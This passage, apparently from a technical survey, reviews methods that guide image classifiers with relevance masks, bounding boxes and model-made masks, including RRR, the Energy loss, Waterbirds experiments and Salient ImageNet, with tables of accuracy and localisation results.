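On Decoy MNIST, Shao and colleagues found that test accuracy recovered in fewer epochs with RBR than with RRR, although training with RBR took nine minutes instead of seven. They used $\lambda = 0.001$ for RBR, whereas Friedrich and colleagues later needed $\lambda = 100{,}000$ on the same dataset with a different network.

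### Correction methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues compared these methods on grey-square versions of the digit and clothing datasets and on the ISIC photographs. Their Grad-CAM version of RRR penalises the heatmap itself outside the relevant region, which differs from the penalty in the plant study. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs. The skin column covers only images without patches, and the last two columns are for the digit dataset.

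| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin | $\lambda$ | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | none | 96 |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 10 | 492 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 1 | 291 |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 100,000 | 1,009 |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 1,000,000 | 451 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | none | 178 |

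All the methods work on the digits, but their results differ on the clothing images. RRR and counterexamples are the most dependable overall, and counterexamples need the least computation because they only double the training data. These conditions are favourable, however, because the researchers chose each $\lambda$ by its accuracy on test images with random shades. RRR was the least sensitive to that choice. RBR and CDEP sometimes did no better than guessing unless the researchers tuned $\lambda$ carefully and capped the penalty.

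No method improved accuracy on the skin images, but several changed the saliency maps considerably. The next table shows the average share of a patch's pixels that each kind of map highlighted. It also shows accuracy on a second test set, which has the same malignant images but only the benign images that have patches.

| Method | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Accuracy, patched benign images |
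|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% | 93.0% |
| RRR | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% | 94.2% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% | 92.3% |
| RBR | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% | 94.5% |
| CDEP | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% | 92.3% |
| Counterexamples | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% | 92.6% |

The accuracies cast doubt on Friedrich and colleagues' view that the cleaner maps prove the corrections work even where accuracy does not improve. Without correction, the network did 4.6 points better when the benign images had patches. With the Grad-CAM penalty the gap was still 3.9 points, although the patches had almost vanished from the Grad-CAM maps. With RRR it grew to 6.1 points. Friedrich and colleagues themselves read the gap as a sign that the networks still used the patches to some extent. Part of the gap may arise because patched lesions are easier to classify, as Rieger and colleagues'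 results suggest, but even then it cannot show that the corrections worked.

The researchers also tested how much the correction depends on the mask by repeating the training on the digits with masks that covered only half of each square, and with masks over an unrelated area that touched neither the square nor the digit. The figures are percentage-point changes in test accuracy compared with no correction.

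| Mask | RRR | RRR with Grad-CAM | RBR | CDEP | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | +19.9 | +18.5 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +20.0 |
| Half of the square | +19.6 | +9.5 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +6.7 |
| Unrelated area | +3.3 | −4.2 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +0.3 |

RRR works nearly as well with half a mask as with a whole one, and a wrong mask has little effect, as one would hope. Counterexamples work less well with half-masks because the other half of the square still reveals the label in every copy. RBR's result with wrong masks varied widely between runs (standard deviation 39.6), probably because training collapsed in some of them.

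CDEP gained almost as much from a meaningless mask as from a correct one. On the clothing images, too, a meaningless mask gave 12.2 of the 18.4 points. Most of CDEP's benefit on these datasets seems to come from a general effect of a very strong penalty, not from the information in the mask. This casts doubt on the earlier skin results. Such an effect could also account for a gain of 0.02 in AUC, and Rieger and colleagues did not try masks in the wrong place.

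RRR also needed masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to overcome the network's reliance on the squares on the digits, in line with the 50 annotated images in Ross and colleagues' colour experiment. Counterexamples required considerably more feedback. In a final test, the researchers let the networks learn the shortcut for 50 epochs before switching the correction on. Networks corrected with RRR, its Grad-CAM version or counterexamples recovered, although accuracy with RRR first fell sharply. Those trained with CDEP or RBR did not.

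### Artefacts that nobody noticed

The patch masks in the skin studies don't stop a network from using other artefacts. Rieger and colleagues noticed that doctors more often place a ruler beside a lesion that turns out to be cancerous. By their rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contain some kind of measuring device. The networks trained with and without CDEP both learned to use the rulers, even though the cue is weak, with an AUC of only about 0.54 by itself. Friedrich and colleagues also found a possible shortcut they had not known about, dark corners in the photographs, when they looked at the heatmaps of a network corrected with RRR.

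The plant masks offer more protection because they penalise gradients everywhere outside the leaf, including on background artefacts that nobody had noticed. A mask around each skin lesion would likewise have excluded most rulers and dark corners, but someone would have had to outline every lesion, and the mask would also have excluded any real evidence in the surrounding skin. Neither kind of mask helps with a shortcut inside the relevant region, which somebody has to notice before it can be corrected.

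*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people can do this from explanations. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in one class, either a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. Networks for which this happened less than 10% of the time served as normal ones.

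The score for saliency maps measures visual similarity and is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table compares each network's input-gradient map, on images containing the tag, with an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Network | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network does not, and on the dog photographs even more than when it does. Someone who already suspects the tag could easily take such a map as confirmation. Without that suspicion, a person may only look at images that lack the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues found no sign of the shortcut in the maps for those images. Even people who knew about the background blur found it hard to detect, because it has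 no distinct shape to highlight.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw saliency maps. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores for how much the prediction depended on named concepts. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings for the classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

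| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but the typical participant who did not know about the shortcut never rejected the faulty classifier. Only concept scores led to rejection, and only among participants who had been told about the shortcut. Concept scores also require someone to name the concept in advance, which is impossible for a shortcut nobody has thought of.

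People do respond to a bad explanation when they know what a good one looks like. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 participants a simulated model learning a simple rule about the corners of tiny images, and told them the rule. As the model's accuracy rose to 100%, trust increased both among participants who saw no explanations and among those who saw correct ones, but it did not increase significantly among those whose explanations pointed to the wrong pixels. The physiologist in the plant study similarly knew that a diagnosis should depend on the leaf. The artefact was also large and visible, and an accuracy of 99% had already made the team suspicious.

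*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic than Adebayo and colleagues, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for directly comparing how well different types of explanation do this. A high score would mean that the explanations contain traces of the shortcut, but a person would still have to recognise those traces before anyone could draw a mask.

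## Everyday photographs with bounding boxes

Relevance masks are much cheaper to make if annotators draw a rectangle around each object instead of outlining it. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these bounding boxes are good enough.

The researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two standard collections of everyday photographs. One photograph can contain several kinds of object, so the network predicts separately whether each class is present. Each class has its own relevance mask. For "bicycle", $M$ is 1 inside every box around a bicycle and 0 elsewhere. Computing a map for every class in a photograph would take several backward passes, so at each training step they randomly picked one of the classes present and penalised only that class's map.

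The separate answers also close the single-logit loophole, because adding the same function to every logit now changes the predictions. It would leave them unchanged only if the class probabilities had to sum to one.

### Networks, explanations and layers

The main comparison covers three versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, each with its own kind of explanation. The ordinary version uses the input multiplied by its gradient, which gives each pixel's linear contribution to the score. The second version, called an $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, uses integrated gradients, which it can compute exactly in a single backward pass, making them fast enough for training. The third, a B-cos network, computes each output as a weighted sum of the input values, with weights that depend on the image, and the terms of that sum are the explanation. Grad-CAM gave results similar to these methods at the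 final layer.

All these explanations can also be computed at deeper layers. The researchers treated a layer's output as the input, computed the map and enlarged it to the size of the photograph. They applied penalties at the input, the last convolutional layer and three layers in between.

### The four losses

Let $A$ be the explanation map for the chosen class, with $H \times W$ values, and let $A^+$ be the same map with negative values set to zero. A hat means that the map has been divided by its largest value (for $\hat{A}$, its largest absolute value). The four losses are

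$$
\begin{aligned}
L_1: &\quad \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \big\lvert M_{hw} - \hat{A}^+_{hw} \big\rvert \\
\text{Per-pixel cross-entropy}: &\quad -\frac{1}{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}} \sum_{h,w} M_{hw} \log \hat{A}^+_{hw} \\
\text{RRR*}: &\quad \sum_{h,w} (1 - M_{hw})\, \hat{A}_{hw}^2 \\
\text{Energy}: &\quad -\frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw} A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{hw}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The $L_1$ loss is lowest when the map fills the box evenly and is zero outside it. Cross-entropy also rewards filling the box but does not constrain the map outside it. RRR* penalises only the part of the map outside the box. The Energy loss, which Rao and colleagues introduced, maximises the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. This share is called the energy share or the EPG (energy-based pointing game) score.

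A map of $2 \times 2$ pixels, with the box covering the top row, shows how the losses differ. The unnormalised penalty in the table is the sum of squares outside the box, as in the original RRR. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Map (top row / bottom row) | Unnormalised | RRR* | $L_1$ | Cross-entropy | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 4, 2 / 2, 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
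| Every value halved: 2, 1 / 1, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Outside set to zero: 4, 2 / 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Box filled evenly: 4, 4 / 2, 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |

Halving every value cuts the unnormalised penalty to a quarter, although the network still relies on the same pixels in the same proportions. A network can therefore lower this penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything, as Heo and colleagues described. The energy share doesn't change, because halving scales its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

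The results for RRR* don't change either, so the Energy loss is not the only loss that protects against flattening. RRR* differs slightly from the method of Ross and colleagues, who penalised unnormalised gradients of log-probabilities. A poor result for RRR* is therefore not direct evidence against RRR.

A drawback of normalising is that both measures can improve while the network stays just as sensitive to the background. If the 4 in the original map grows to 8, the network relies relatively more on the object, so RRR* falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and the energy share rises from 0.75 to 0.83, but the attribution outside the box is still 2.

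The energy share is $I/(I+O)$, where $I$ is the total positive attribution inside the box and $O$ is the total outside. Raising any positive value inside the box changes the share at a rate of $O/(I+O)^2$, and raising one outside changes it at a rate of $-I/(I+O)^2$. In the original map, with $I = 6$ and $O = 2$, these rates are about 0.03 and −0.09. Every pixel inside the box counts equally, so the loss does not depend on where in the box the evidence lies. As with GradMask's unsquared penalty, the rate for outside pixels does not fall towards zero as their attribution shrinks.

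The Energy loss counts only positive attribution, so it does not penalise the use of evidence outside the box that lowers a score. For example, a network could give "bicycle" a high score by default and lower it when the street looks empty, without being penalised. *Attri-Net* (2024), a chest X-ray classifier that builds its explanations into its decisions, uses the same ratio with absolute values, so negative attribution counts too.

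### Trade-off curves instead of a single penalty weight

Rao and colleagues first fine-tuned each network on the photographs without a penalty, then continued with one, for 50 epochs on VOC and 10 on COCO. They repeated this with three values of $\lambda$ for every combination of network, layer and loss, rather than choosing one best value. The values were 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005 for the Energy loss, and about a hundred times smaller for RRR* because the losses differ in size.

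The researchers treated the model from each epoch of each run as a candidate, so a single combination on VOC had about 150. They dropped a candidate only if another was at least as good on F1, energy share and IoU on validation photographs, and better on at least one. Suppose model A scores 80 on F1, 60 on energy share and 30 on IoU, model B scores 78, 70 and 28, and model C scores 77, 68 and 27. They would drop C because B beats it on all three. They would keep both A and B, because choosing between them depends on how much F1 and IoU one would give up for a higher energy share.

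This comparison of losses is fair because if one loss gives a better trade-off along the whole curve, its advantage does not depend on a lucky $\lambda$ or on how one weighs the measures. Using a model still requires picking a point on the curve. For their example images, Rao and colleagues took the model with the highest energy share among those that lost at most 5 points of F1. This rule can be used to set $\lambda$, but it cannot detect a shortcut that is also present in the validation photographs.

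### Localisation on VOC and COCO

The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between energy share and F1 for all three network types on both datasets. The $L_1$ loss gave the best IoU in almost every case. As expected, each loss does best on the measure it resembles. For a better test, Rao and colleagues used the object outlines available for some of the VOC test photographs to measure how much of the attribution inside a box fell on the object rather than the background. The Energy loss beat $L_1$ on this measure in every configuration, although training had used only boxes.

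A network can do well on one localisation score and poorly on the other. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reused two of the B-cos networks trained on VOC. The one selected for energy share had an energy share of 75.7% and an IoU of 21.3%, while the one selected for IoU had an energy share of 65.0% and an IoU of 49.7%. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 72.5% and 72.8%. Part of the difference between the localisation scores arises because objects don't fill their boxes. If an object fills 40% of its box, a map that covers exactly the object has an energy share of 100% but an IoU of 40%.

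The results also depended on the type of network. With the Energy loss at the input, the B-cos network reached an energy share of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%. The best energy share was 55.8% for the ordinary network, with an F1 of 69.0%, and 62.3% for the $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, with an F1 of 68.9%. Rao and colleagues suggest that the input-level maps of these last two networks are too noisy to optimise easily. At the final layer, all three networks improved consistently.

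Penalising a deeper layer also saves time, because the backward pass that computes the explanation can stop there. For the B-cos network, a penalty at a middle layer made training about 1.7 times faster and improved the input-level map nearly as much as a penalty at the input. But deeper layers give coarser maps. On chest X-rays, Faruqui and Dubey found that their final-layer penalty helped least when a box was far smaller than one cell of the heatmap.

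### Few boxes and loose boxes

Adding boxes to just 25 of the VOC training photographs (1%) raised the energy share by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3. IoU improved less, by at most 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. Boxes for 10% of the photographs gave results close to those from boxes for all of them. When boxes were scarce, the researchers raised $\lambda$ to keep the two parts of the loss balanced. For the Energy loss they made it a hundred times higher, so each annotated photograph had far more influence than usual.

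They also enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. This barely changed the results with the Energy loss but clearly worsened those with $L_1$. With a larger box, the Energy loss allows attribution over a wider area but doesn't reward spreading it there, whereas $L_1$ pushes the map to fill the whole box. If both sides of a box grow by half, its area grows to 2.25 times the original, and most of the added area is background.

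Rao and colleagues describe this as robustness to annotation errors, but enlargement is only one kind of error, and a mild one for this loss. If a box cut off part of the object, the loss would penalise real evidence. The loss would also leave a shortcut unpenalised if the box contained it, and enlarging a box makes that more likely.

### Why context helps on ordinary photographs

On the ordinary VOC and COCO test photographs, better localisation usually came with a lower F1. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs resemble the training ones, so context is as informative in testing as in training. A guided network can use less of that context.

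Suppose a blurred shape is equally likely to be a bicycle or something else, and people appear in 60% of the photographs where such a shape is a bicycle and in 30% of the others. Seeing a person then doubles the odds that the shape is a bicycle, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. A network that ignores the person stays at 50% and makes more mistakes. If the model is later used where people and bicycles are unrelated, the same adjustment adds errors.

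Some guided $\mathcal{X}$-DNNs were exceptions, gaining both 1.4 points of F1 and 7.2 points of energy share. Some ordinary networks also improved on both measures when the penalty was at the final layer. Gains this small could partly come from the extra training epochs or from having many checkpoints to choose from. In a later benchmark with planted shortcuts, Dembinsky and colleagues likewise found that penalties on explanations improved localisation much more than accuracy.

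### Waterbirds-100

Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100 to test whether guidance helps when context is misleading. This stricter version of Waterbirds comes from *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a model can classify them by background alone. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

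The training labels could therefore refer to the bird or to the background. Petryk and colleagues used this ambiguity to define a reversed task, in which the network is meant to learn to tell land from water using the same training images and labels. They guided their networks with maps from a model trained on images and captions. Rao and colleagues instead used bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training images. $M$ is 1 inside the box for the usual task and 1 outside it for the reversed task.

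They also removed the unfamiliar combinations from the validation set, since tuning on them would reveal what the test looks like. They used $\lambda = 0.05$ and picked the epoch with the best accuracy on the remaining validation images, which all fit the shortcut.

For the B-cos network, the Energy loss at the input raised what the paper calls worst-group accuracy (accuracy on waterbirds on land) from 43.4% to 56.1%, and $L_1$ raised it to 51.1%. However, the paper's full results show that accuracy was lower for landbirds on water, where the Energy loss raised it from 37.2% to 40.4%. Worst-group accuracy as usually defined therefore rose by about 3 points, not 13. Landbirds on water also make up about 39% of the test images, which is why overall accuracy rose only from 68.7% to 71.2%.

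The reversed task serves as a control. On an unfamiliar combination, an answer that is correct in one task is wrong in the other, so the results of both tasks can be put on the same scale. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified by the bird rather than the background. All the penalties use the Energy loss.

| Network and penalised layer | Landbirds on water: no penalty | $M=1$ on bird | $M=1$ on background | Waterbirds on land: no penalty | $M=1$ on bird | $M=1$ on background |
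|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | 37.2 | 40.4 | 29.8 | 43.4 | 56.1 | 37.2 |
| B-cos, final | 37.2 | 41.0 | 29.9 | 43.4 | 53.1 | 39.8 |
| $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, input | 39.8 | 47.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 | 49.2 | 36.1 |
| $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, final | 39.8 | 42.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 37.7 |
| Ordinary, input | 39.6 | 42.4 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary, final | 39.6 | 56.1 | 40.6 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 43.5 |

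In every row but one, the network relied on the bird clearly more when the mask marked the bird than when it marked the background. The training images and labels were the same, so the difference must come from the masks. This comparison is much better evidence than an improvement over training without a penalty, which regularisation in general could also produce, as it apparently did for CDEP on the grey squares.

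The exception is the ordinary network with a penalty at the input, the case closest to RRR. The two masks gave nearly the same result for waterbirds on land, and the difference for landbirds on water was in the wrong direction. These are averages of four runs that varied a good deal, so the reversal may be noise, but there is no sign that the mask worked. Bassi and colleagues had also found that RRR did poorly in a deep network. The ordinary network made the largest gain in the table when the penalty was at the final layer, where its true worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 56.1%.

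Even that network relies heavily on the background. It classified over 99% of landbirds on land correctly, but only 56.1% of landbirds on water.

### An independent comparison

*Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) compares the bounding-box method with other ways of guiding a ResNet-50. It uses the original Waterbirds dataset and a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to detect a smile. Nearly all the smiling people in the portraits have black hair, and nearly all the others have blond hair. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Each figure is an average over five runs, except the one for the starting network.

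| Method | Annotation | Waterbirds | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | none | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| More training, no penalty | none | 22.5% | 37.8% |
| RRR | exact mask | 54.0% | 42.2% |
| GradMask | exact mask | 58.4% | 8.4% |
| Activation matching | exact mask | 64.6% | 41.3% |
| Rao and colleagues' method | box | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | yes or no | 72.3% | 83.3% |

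On Waterbirds, training with boxes did better than the three methods that used exact masks. But the 38-point gain partly reflects a weak starting network. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network scored only about 6 points less than the one trained with boxes.

On the portraits, boxes made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues explain that a rectangle around the eyes and mouth also covers the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls, so the shortcut lies inside the box. This can only be part of the reason, because RRR and activation matching had exact masks and still reached only about 42%.

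Their own method needs no boxes. People look at a Grad-CAM heatmap from the starting network and say whether it highlights the right thing. The heatmap then serves as the mask. If two people say yes, training penalises heat outside the highlighted area, and if both say no, it penalises heat inside. On Waterbirds, training with answers for about 500 images worked nearly as well as with answers for all 4,795. The method depends on the starting network's heatmaps sometimes being right, since the "yes" images contributed most of the improvement.

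### Passing on what the boxes taught

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined whether a guided network can transfer its focus to a smaller one. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". They added a term that encourages similarity between the student's and teacher's explanations, measured by the cosine similarity of the two explanation maps.

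When the teacher was selected for energy share, the student's energy share on VOC was 60.1% with ordinary distillation and 71.1% with the extra term. The student's F1 also rose, from 60.1% to 67.6%. The student did not use the boxes directly.

On Waterbirds-100, the teacher was an ordinary ResNet-50 that Rao and colleagues had guided towards the bird. Four kinds of student scored between 20.5% and 27.5% on unfamiliar combinations of bird and background after ordinary distillation, and between 32.2% and 37.8% with the extra term, which matches their explanations to the teacher's. Because bird and background agree in every training image, the teacher's outputs alone give a student little information about which cue to use. Even with the extra term, the students followed the background more often than the bird.

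### Penalising only the regions that matter

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, object that methods such as RRR push down everything outside the box, whether or not it contributes much to the decision. They divide the image into regions and score a set of regions $S$ by

$$F(S) = p(y \mid S) + 1 - p(y \mid \text{the image without } S),$$

where $p(y \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of the correct class when the network sees only that part. If a patch of water alone gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.7, and the image without it gives 0.4, the patch scores 1.3. A search then ranks the regions by how much they add to this score.

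The first part of the penalty applies only if the top-ranked region lies mostly outside the box. The second part penalises outside regions further down the ranking, but only for what they add to the score. Hiding a whole region measures the effect of a larger change than a gradient can.

Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy and better localisation, both for image classifiers and for an agent that clicks on elements of a screen, although the agent experiment was a single run on 936 tasks. For the classifiers, localisation also improved in most comparisons when measured with explanation methods that training had not used. They also trained control networks that used the same boxes without a penalty on explanations, for example by pasting the object onto random backgrounds. Without such controls, an experiment can show that boxes help, but not that penalising the explanation is the best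 way to use them.

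## Masks produced by models instead of annotators

ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, far too many to outline by hand. Several groups have therefore used models to draw the masks. A model that has learned only from class labels cannot tell a shortcut from the object, so it needs other information about what is relevant. Some methods get this information from a small number of human judgements, others get it from a sentence or from labels for a known shortcut, and two do without it.

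### Labelling neurons instead of images

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to label neurons. They call a feature "core" if it is part of the object and "spurious" if it merely tends to appear with it, such as the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because the neurons of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.
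2. For each class, rank the neurons in the last layer before the output by their average contribution to the class score, which is the neuron's activation times its weight. Keep the top five.
3. Show crowd workers the five images that activate a neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responds, and ask whether the highlighted part belongs to the main object.
4. Apply the answer to many other images of that class. The neuron's activation map on each image becomes a soft mask for a core or a spurious feature.

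For 232 classes, this meant judging 1,160 class-neuron pairs, which produced masks for about 52,000 images. Singla and Feizi also had workers check more images and found that the labels generalized well to them.

The masks are coarse because a ResNet-50's activation map has only 7 × 7 cells for an image of the usual size. They also cover only features that this particular network uses heavily, so a shortcut that another network relies on may have no mask.

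Lee and colleagues also labelled neurons in a second version of their yes-or-no method. Participants judged three image patches for each neuron. The researchers then removed the neurons whose patches were mostly irrelevant (1,034 of 2,048 on Waterbirds) and retrained the output layer. This requires no mask, but it can only keep or remove a whole neuron, even one that responds to both the bird and the water.

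### Relative core sensitivity

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the masks to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images, enough to train on. With $M = 1$ on the core features, they tried adding random noise to the rest of the image and penalising input gradients there. Their best result was a 12-percentage-point gain over ordinary training in core accuracy (accuracy on images with noise outside the core region), with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Since core accuracy is measured on noisy images, part of such a gain may come from the network learning to handle noise during training.

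Core accuracy alone cannot separate a network that ignores the background from one that simply tolerates noise well. The researchers therefore also put the noise on the core region. Let $C$ be the accuracy with noise outside the core region, $S$ the accuracy with noise on it, and $\bar a = (C + S)/2$ their average. Relative core sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{C - S}{2 \min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)} .$$

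The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. Both accuracies lie between 0 and 1 and are equally far from $\bar a$, so neither can be further from it than the nearer of 0 and 1. The score therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the core region does more harm. Accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85 give $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$, while 0.55 and 0.45 give $0.1/1 = 0.1$. The 10-point gap counts for more in the first case because the average is close to 1, which limits how large the gap can be.

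Singla and colleagues tested 42 pretrained networks and found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, was highly susceptible to these features when used as a classifier, which is a concern if CLIP is to produce the masks.

### A sentence turned into a mask

Petryk and colleagues used CLIP to produce masks in GALS, the method for which they built Waterbirds-100. CLIP computes a similarity score between an image and a sentence such as "a photo of a bird". A gradient-based saliency map of that score shows which parts of the image raise it, and this map replaces $M$. The classifier then trains with an RRR-style penalty on its input gradients wherever the map is low. One description serves the whole dataset, so nobody has to outline the relevant region in thousands of images.

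The sentence has to name the right object. It says "bird" rather than "waterbird", which is probably safer even though the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Captions that mention waterbirds usually accompany pictures containing water, so the word "waterbird" could shift the map towards the background.

GALS raised worst-group accuracy on both the original Waterbirds and Waterbirds-100. Those datasets suit it well because the shortcut and the object are in different places and have different everyday names. It would be harder to write a sentence that excludes a hospital's metal token or a subtle difference in contrast.

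### Foreground masks for vision transformers

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, used masks to fine-tune transformers already trained on ImageNet. Their loss acts on a relevance map $R$ built from attention. In each layer, the method multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the class score with respect to them, keeps the positive values and averages over the attention heads. It then combines the layers into one map of the image. The loss is, in outline,

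$$\lambda_{\text{bg}} \big\lVert (1-M)\,R \big\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{fg}} \big\lVert M\,(1 - R) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{cls}}\, \ell\big(f(x), \hat y\big).$$

The first term lowers relevance in the background and the second raises it on the object. In the last term, $\hat y$ is the class that the model already predicts, so fine-tuning does not need the correct label.

The masks covered 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, and came either from human segmentations or from TokenCut, a program that separates foreground from background using the features of a transformer trained without labels. With either source, these images were enough to improve accuracy on several test sets with unusual backgrounds, poses or styles, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell slightly, much as it had with bounding boxes.

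TokenCut finds the most prominent object, which is not always the one in the label. In a photograph labelled "seat belt", it could easily pick the driver.

### Matching gradients to human importance maps

Human judgements can also scale up if they are cheap to collect. In the online game ClickMe, players painted the parts of an image that they thought would help a partner recognise it. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used the resulting importance maps for nearly 200,000 ImageNet images. They trained networks to make the input gradient of the correct class resemble the human map at several resolutions.

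Fel and colleagues standardise both maps first, so that only their pattern matters. This removes the need to know the gradient size, which had deterred Ross and colleagues from setting such a target. They also set every value below the map's average to zero, so the loss does not count weak sensitivity to the background, however widespread.

Across 84 networks, they found that the most accurate ones had become less similar to humans in which parts of an image influenced their classifications. Their training method improved both similarity and accuracy. The first finding matters more for interpretability, because it shows that better classifiers do not automatically come with explanations that people find sensible. The improvement in similarity shows only that the gradient maps became more plausible, because the loss trains the same gradients that the comparison measures.

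### Masks from an object detector

*NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) checks written specifications against photographs, using classifiers for attributes such as where an aircraft's engines are. This required masks for the parts of aircraft. OWLv2, a detector that finds objects from their names, drew boxes around the parts. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation program, then turned the boxes into masks, which nobody corrected by hand.

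The paper's own loss acts on class activation maps, which are similar to Grad-CAM. If $p$ is the probability that a classifier gives to an attribute, and $q$ is close to 1 when enough of the map's heat falls on the right part, the loss is $p(1-q)$. The loss therefore penalises a confident prediction with misplaced heat much more than an unconfident one.

The researchers also retrained RRR and GradMask on the same masks. They measured how often the hottest point of a map fell on the right part:

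| Training | Automatic masks | Human outlines |
|---|---|---|
| No localisation term | 0.10 | not stated |
| RRR | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GradMask | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The paper's own loss | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The RRR and GradMask figures are calculated from the differences the paper reports. On the automatic masks, both methods do worse than a network with no localisation term. One likely reason is that the scored maps appear to be class activation maps, which the paper's loss trains directly and the gradient penalties do not. A gradient penalty also only lowers sensitivity outside the part and does not reward heat on the part itself. Classification accuracy cannot settle the matter, because always giving the same answer would score 0.926.

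In their first runs, Basciano and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and left batch normalisation in its usual training mode. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values by their average and spread over the batch, so the output for one photograph, and its input gradient, depend on the other photographs. For the final comparison, they held the average and spread fixed while computing the penalty, and tried three values of $\lambda$ a factor of ten apart. They tested each value with one random seed on validation images, then trained three networks with the best. They acknowledge that, with this fix, the penalty no longer restrains the network as people use it, with stored averages instead of those of the batch.

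Shuffled masks serve as a control. With the paper's own loss, they gave a score of 0.36, compared with 0.78 for correct masks over eight seeds. The score with shuffled masks was still more than three times that of a network without any localisation term.

### A second classifier that finds the shortcut

If somebody can name the shortcut and label it in each image, a classifier can learn where it is. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two ResNet-50 networks side by side. One predicts the class $y$, such as the breed of a dog, and the other predicts the confounder $c$, such as the type of background. The loss adds a penalty when their Grad-CAM heatmaps $H_y$ and $H_c$ are similar:

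$$L = \ell_y + \lambda_c\, \ell_c + \lambda\, \mathrm{sim}(H_y, H_c).$$

The second heatmap thus serves as $1 - M$. The method treats the channel weights in Grad-CAM as constants during training, which avoids second derivatives. An epoch still takes almost twice as long as in ordinary training.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. Spawrious consists of computer-generated pictures of dogs, with backgrounds that change between training and testing. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the confounder is the person's sex. Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group and uses no explanations.

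| Method | Spawrious (hard) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.9% | 23.7% | 39.6% |
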